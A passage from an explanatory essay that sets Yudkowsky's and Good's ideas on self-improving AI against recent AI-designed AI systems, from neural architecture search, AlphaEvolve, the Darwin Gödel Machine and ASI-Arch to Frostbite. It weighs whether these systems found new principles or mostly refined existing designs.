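New hardware plays a smaller part in Yudkowsky's account than in Good's, but it is one of ten advantages he thinks artificial minds could have over human ones. He reports that the front part of the human brain is about six times as large as one would expect in a typical primate, and that the change took some five million years. Computing power that doubles every 18 months increases sixfold in 3.9 years. An AI project with an impressive result might also attract the money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power at once. Yudkowsky calls this impressive "even granted that intelligence is more software than hardware".

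He also gives a reason, which Good does not, for expecting principles that the brain never used. Good rather trusted the brain's design. He thought that it probably contained few useless leftovers from evolution, and that people would have thicker cortices if thicker ones were better. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that evolution "often finds good ways, but rarely the best ways", because it cannot plan several changes together. In his example, an eye needs five parts, each of which depends on a separate gene that a fifth of the population carries. The chance that any one animal has all five is:

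(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125

Natural selection can hardly favour a combination of parts that almost never occurs, unless each part is useful by itself. An intelligent designer can put in all five at once, and so could reach designs that evolution could not. Some of these might be much better than the brain's.

This shows that there is probably room for new principles, but not that a machine would find them. It also applies to the people who build the first machine, who might depart from the human design sooner than Good expected. But Yudkowsky warns that features of the brain that look accidental usually turn out to have a purpose, and that designers who simplify them should worry about leaving out something important.

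Yudkowsky's best candidate for a new principle is a sense for computer code. People recognise shapes and colours without effort but have to reason their way through a program, and he compares a programmer to a blind painter who puts in one dot at a time. An AI with a built-in sense for code might see a program's structure directly. It could then program better than people while remaining worse at many other things.

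Good's argument begins only once a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. The kind of AI Yudkowsky described could start redesigning itself much earlier, and by the time it was ultraintelligent it might already work on principles that no person had chosen. In 2002 this was entirely speculative. Yudkowsky noted that no existing AI could reach even the second of his four stages, at least without help.

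## What AI systems have produced when they design AI

Good declined to guess what principles later machines would devise, but AI systems have been designing parts of other AI systems for about a decade, and people can examine the results. A result introduces a new principle if it works in a way the earlier design did not, as when an electric motor replaces a car's petrol engine. A result that does the same thing with more parts, better settings or less waste is a refinement, like a larger petrol engine.

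A machine can pass this test by using an idea that people already had, so it also matters where the idea came from.

### Neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program designs a neural net, trains it, measures how well it does and uses the result to design another. The best-known early example is Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They used a small neural net, called the controller, as the designer, and one of its tasks was to design nets that classify pictures.

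These nets consist of layers of filters, which are small grids of connections that scan the picture. For each layer, the controller chose a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a number of filters from a list of four, and which earlier layers to connect to it. A computer then trained the net and tested it on 5,000 pictures it had not trained on. The better the net did, the more likely the controller became to make similar choices again. It tried 12,800 nets this way, using 800 processors at once. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this took three to four weeks, though other researchers soon found methods that needed much less computing.

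Each layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible settings, so a net of 15 layers has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, not counting the connections between layers. But all of these nets are of the same kind, and by the test above, the controller's nets were refinements. Its best design misclassified 4.47 per cent of the test pictures. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the figure to 3.65 per cent. The best net that people had designed misclassified 3.46 per cent.

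The controller also designed a part for nets that read text one word at a time and carry a memory from each word to the next. The usual part was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which people had invented in 1997. The controller could choose from about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, and Zoph and Le let it try 15,000. The best one beat the LSTM, but its first few steps looked much like an LSTM's. This is not very surprising, because Zoph and Le had modelled the memory in their search space on the LSTM's.

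A year later, people invented the transformer, which most language models now use. It compares each word directly with other words, an operation called attention, instead of passing a memory along the text. The controller could not have found this design, because every design in its search space used only the current word and the memory of earlier ones.

### AlphaEvolve

A language model can write any program, so a search that uses one does not need a fixed list of options. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini language models repeatedly rewrite a program. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, code that scores each new version. The system shows the models some earlier versions with their scores, runs the changes they propose and stores the results for later rounds.

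AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the four-by-four case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. Applied five times, to matrices 1,024 numbers wide, it needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It is a refinement, because it saves multiplications in the same general way as Strassen's method, by adding numbers together before multiplying them.

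AlphaEvolve produced the program that found this method by starting from a standard search program and changing it 15 times. The final version adds random noise, occasionally replaces values at random, and pushes values towards whole and half numbers. The original did none of these things, so the new program passes the test in a small way, but AI researchers already used similar tricks.

AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's own computing are more clearly refinements. It made a routine used in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. The routine still performs the same mathematical operation. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention routine by 32 per cent and recovered 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres through better scheduling.

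Gemini models do the rewriting in AlphaEvolve, so the system has helped to train its own successors. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, and faster training does not by itself make the next model a better designer.

By 2026, engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design Google's AI chips. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. The circuit might use a new principle, but the announcement does not explain how it works, and a refinement of an existing design can also be counterintuitive.

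People still have to decide what AlphaEvolve should aim for, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also cannot work on problems that require manual experiments, because its solutions must be scored automatically.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

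The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

The system begins with a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that gives it tools and a procedure for using them. In each round, an agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its program. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive, and later agents can descend from any agent in the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20 per cent at the start. On another test, Polyglot, it solved 30.7 per cent, up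 from 14.2 per cent.

The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, which is a refinement. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. The original agent had no such step, so this passes the test, but people had already built AI systems that worked this way. The language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues mention retraining it as a possible next step, which would need much more computing power.

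One of their comparisons tests Good's unstated premise that better machines are better designers. In a second version of the experiment, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never designed anything. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full version kept improving. This is good evidence for the premise on a small scale, though it covers only 80 rounds and one kind of work.

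Later systems let agents change more of the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing which agents to modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it makes modifications. This is close to Good's 1958 idea of improving a procedure for improving procedures.

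### ASI-Arch and the "AlphaGo moment"

In July 2025, Xu, Liu and colleagues released a paper titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". AlphaGo was the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, partly with moves that experts had not expected. Xu, Liu and colleagues have since renamed the paper *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, which fits its reported results better. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under the original title.

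Their system, ASI-Arch, works on linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of comparing its words, whereas linear attention only doubles it. Language models propose a change to DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design, then write the code, train a small network and analyse the result. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of its designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of them at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at a still larger size. The best averaged 52.01 per cent over 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human design.

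Most of that gain comes from the eight tests that ASI-Arch had used during its search. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests, but by only 0.25 on the six new ones. Differences of this size may be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than the original in the same comparison. ASI-Arch's five designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory.

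Xu and colleagues report that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and conclude from this that breakthroughs grow steadily with computing power. But they counted designs that beat a fixed standard, and that count can keep rising even if the best design has stopped improving.

The new designs send information along several paths, and adjustable gates control how much each path contributes. DeltaNet lacked this arrangement, so the designs pass the test, but people had been using gates since the LSTM. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort all the ideas by origin. It attributed 51.7 per cent to papers by people, 38.2 per cent to ASI-Arch's own experiments and 10.1 per cent to original thinking. Among the best 105 designs, the share attributed to original thinking was 6.6 per cent.

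ASI-Arch found something useful, because the rules it drew from its best designs also improved three other kinds of neural network, by between 0.14 and 2.05 points. But unlike the play that made AlphaGo famous, its designs mostly recombined what people already knew.

### Research agents and chip designers in 2026

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch reduces AI research to a simple loop. As *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes it, a language model agent edits the file that defines and trains a small net, then trains the net for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the net predicts text better than before and undoes it otherwise. It can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

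In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and checked an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks. Two people had written the chip's architecture specification, so the system worked out the details of a plan they had already chosen.

Frostbite, a processor from November 2026, is a stronger candidate for a new principle, because AI agents designed the architecture as well. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that in tests before manufacture it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a core that carries out its instructions in order. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose the 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune their designs. On the other 15, Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per watt,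 so most of its advantage did not depend on tuning. Frostbite is still a borderline case, because a large gain does not prove that a design works in a new way, and a new architecture can be a new arrangement of familiar parts.

The table shows what people fixed in advance for the systems that design software.

| System | What it could change | Score to raise | Size of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search (pictures) | Filters and connections between layers | Accuracy on 5,000 pictures | 50 passes through the training pictures |
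| AlphaEvolve | The marked parts of a program | Whatever the user's evaluator measures | From seconds to about 100 hours of computing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program, but not its language model | Share of programming tasks solved | 10 tasks at first, up to 200 for the best agents |
| ASI-Arch | The design of a linear-attention net | Prediction error, test results and a language model's opinion | 20 million connection strengths at first, up to 1.3 billion for the best five |
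| Autoresearch | The file that defines and trains the net | Accuracy at predicting text | Five minutes of training |

Some of these choices make a new principle hard to find even for a good designer. ASI-Arch automatically discards any design whose prediction error in training is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's. This is a sensible precaution, because such a large drop usually means that the net has access to the words it is supposed to predict, but it would also discard a real breakthrough that reduced the error by that much.

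Autoresearch undoes every change that does not help immediately, so it cannot make two changes one after the other if they are useful only together. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by keeping its weaker agents. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

### What new principles have been worth

One study estimated that improvements designed by people made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much each kind of improvement contributed to this gain.

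They began with a small transformer and removed the improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computing power it needed to reach the same standard. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from LSTM to transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and together they gave a factor of only 7.9. This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

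Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. At the most demanding standard they compared, the transformer was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a factor of 352. The table breaks down their total estimate of 3,360.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | Share of doublings |
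|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between the size of the net and the amount of training text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |

The transformer is a new principle because it works in a way the LSTM did not, while changing the balance between model size and the amount of training text is a refinement. One new principle thus accounts for nearly three-quarters of the measured gain. But over roughly the same period, developers also increased the computing power they used for training about ten-millionfold. Of about 35 doublings in total, this increase contributed 23, the transformer 8.5 and everything else a little over 3.

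The transformer's gain is hard to separate from the effect of scale, however, because most of it appears only at large scale. For small nets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total improvement from all sources is less than a hundredfold. They warn that researchers may overlook an important idea because it looks modest, or even harmful, when tested on a small net. A search that relies on five-minute training runs could easily miss such ideas.

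The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million connection strengths, far fewer than a leading model of 2023, and the LSTM might do better at large sizes with settings nobody has looked for. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up anyway. Designers with a fixed amount of computing power might have found other methods.

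These results also show that machines could seem to improve quickly without anyone discovering anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep training the same kind of transformer with increasing computing power, its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

### Why AI systems have mostly produced refinements

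One explanation is that the AI systems doing the designing are not clever enough yet. Good was writing about ultraintelligent machines, and none of these systems is one. ASI-Arch searched with language models from 2025, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used a 2024 model to make its modifications. Much better models are available now, and the most recent result, Frostbite's, is also the most plausible candidate for a new principle.

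Another explanation is that refining existing designs works better than trying original ideas at every level of ability, so even an ultraintelligent machine would mostly refine. This fits the smaller share of original ideas among ASI-Arch's best designs. Sakana AI (2026) observes that the standard components of AI systems work so well that tweaking them still brings progress. But the company still wants researchers to look for alternatives, and would be surprised if no major breakthroughs were left.

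The transformer is strong evidence against the idea that refinement always brings more improvement for the same effort. People are not ultraintelligent, yet their one large change of principle brought far more improvement than all the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But this comparison leaves out the effort spent on new ideas that failed. Suppose an attempt at a refinement brings a hundredth of a doubling on average, while an attempt at a new principle takes ten times as much effort and brings 8.5 doublings if it works. New principles are then the better choice for a designer who succeeds in more than about one attempt in 85.

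A more capable designer would presumably find new principles more often, but might also gain more from each refinement. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare designers of different ability. They could give a series of increasingly capable AI systems the same computing power, let them change anything, and measure how much of the improvement comes from new principles. If that share rises with ability, the lack of new principles so far is probably due to the designers' limited ability. If it stays low even for systems that design better than people, refinement is probably the more productive approach.

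*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) uses a method that researchers could adapt for this. It compares an agent allowed to change both a network's architecture and its settings with an agent allowed to change only the settings. The difference between their results shows how much the architectural changes add. Researchers would still have to check which of those changes introduced new principles, and would need training runs much longer than the paper's five minutes.

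If no new principles turned up, there may also have been none left to find. Researchers could rule this out by training a language model only on text from before 2017, the year the transformer was published, and asking it to improve on the LSTM. If the model could not come up with anything like the transformer, it would lack the ability to find new principles. If it could describe such a design when asked for new ideas, but kept adjusting the LSTM when given a limited budget and a score to raise, that would suggest that refinement seemed the better way to use the budget.

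For now, the transformer makes lack of ability the more likely explanation, but only slightly, because people took twenty years to get from the LSTM to the transformer and the longest search described here lasted a few weeks.
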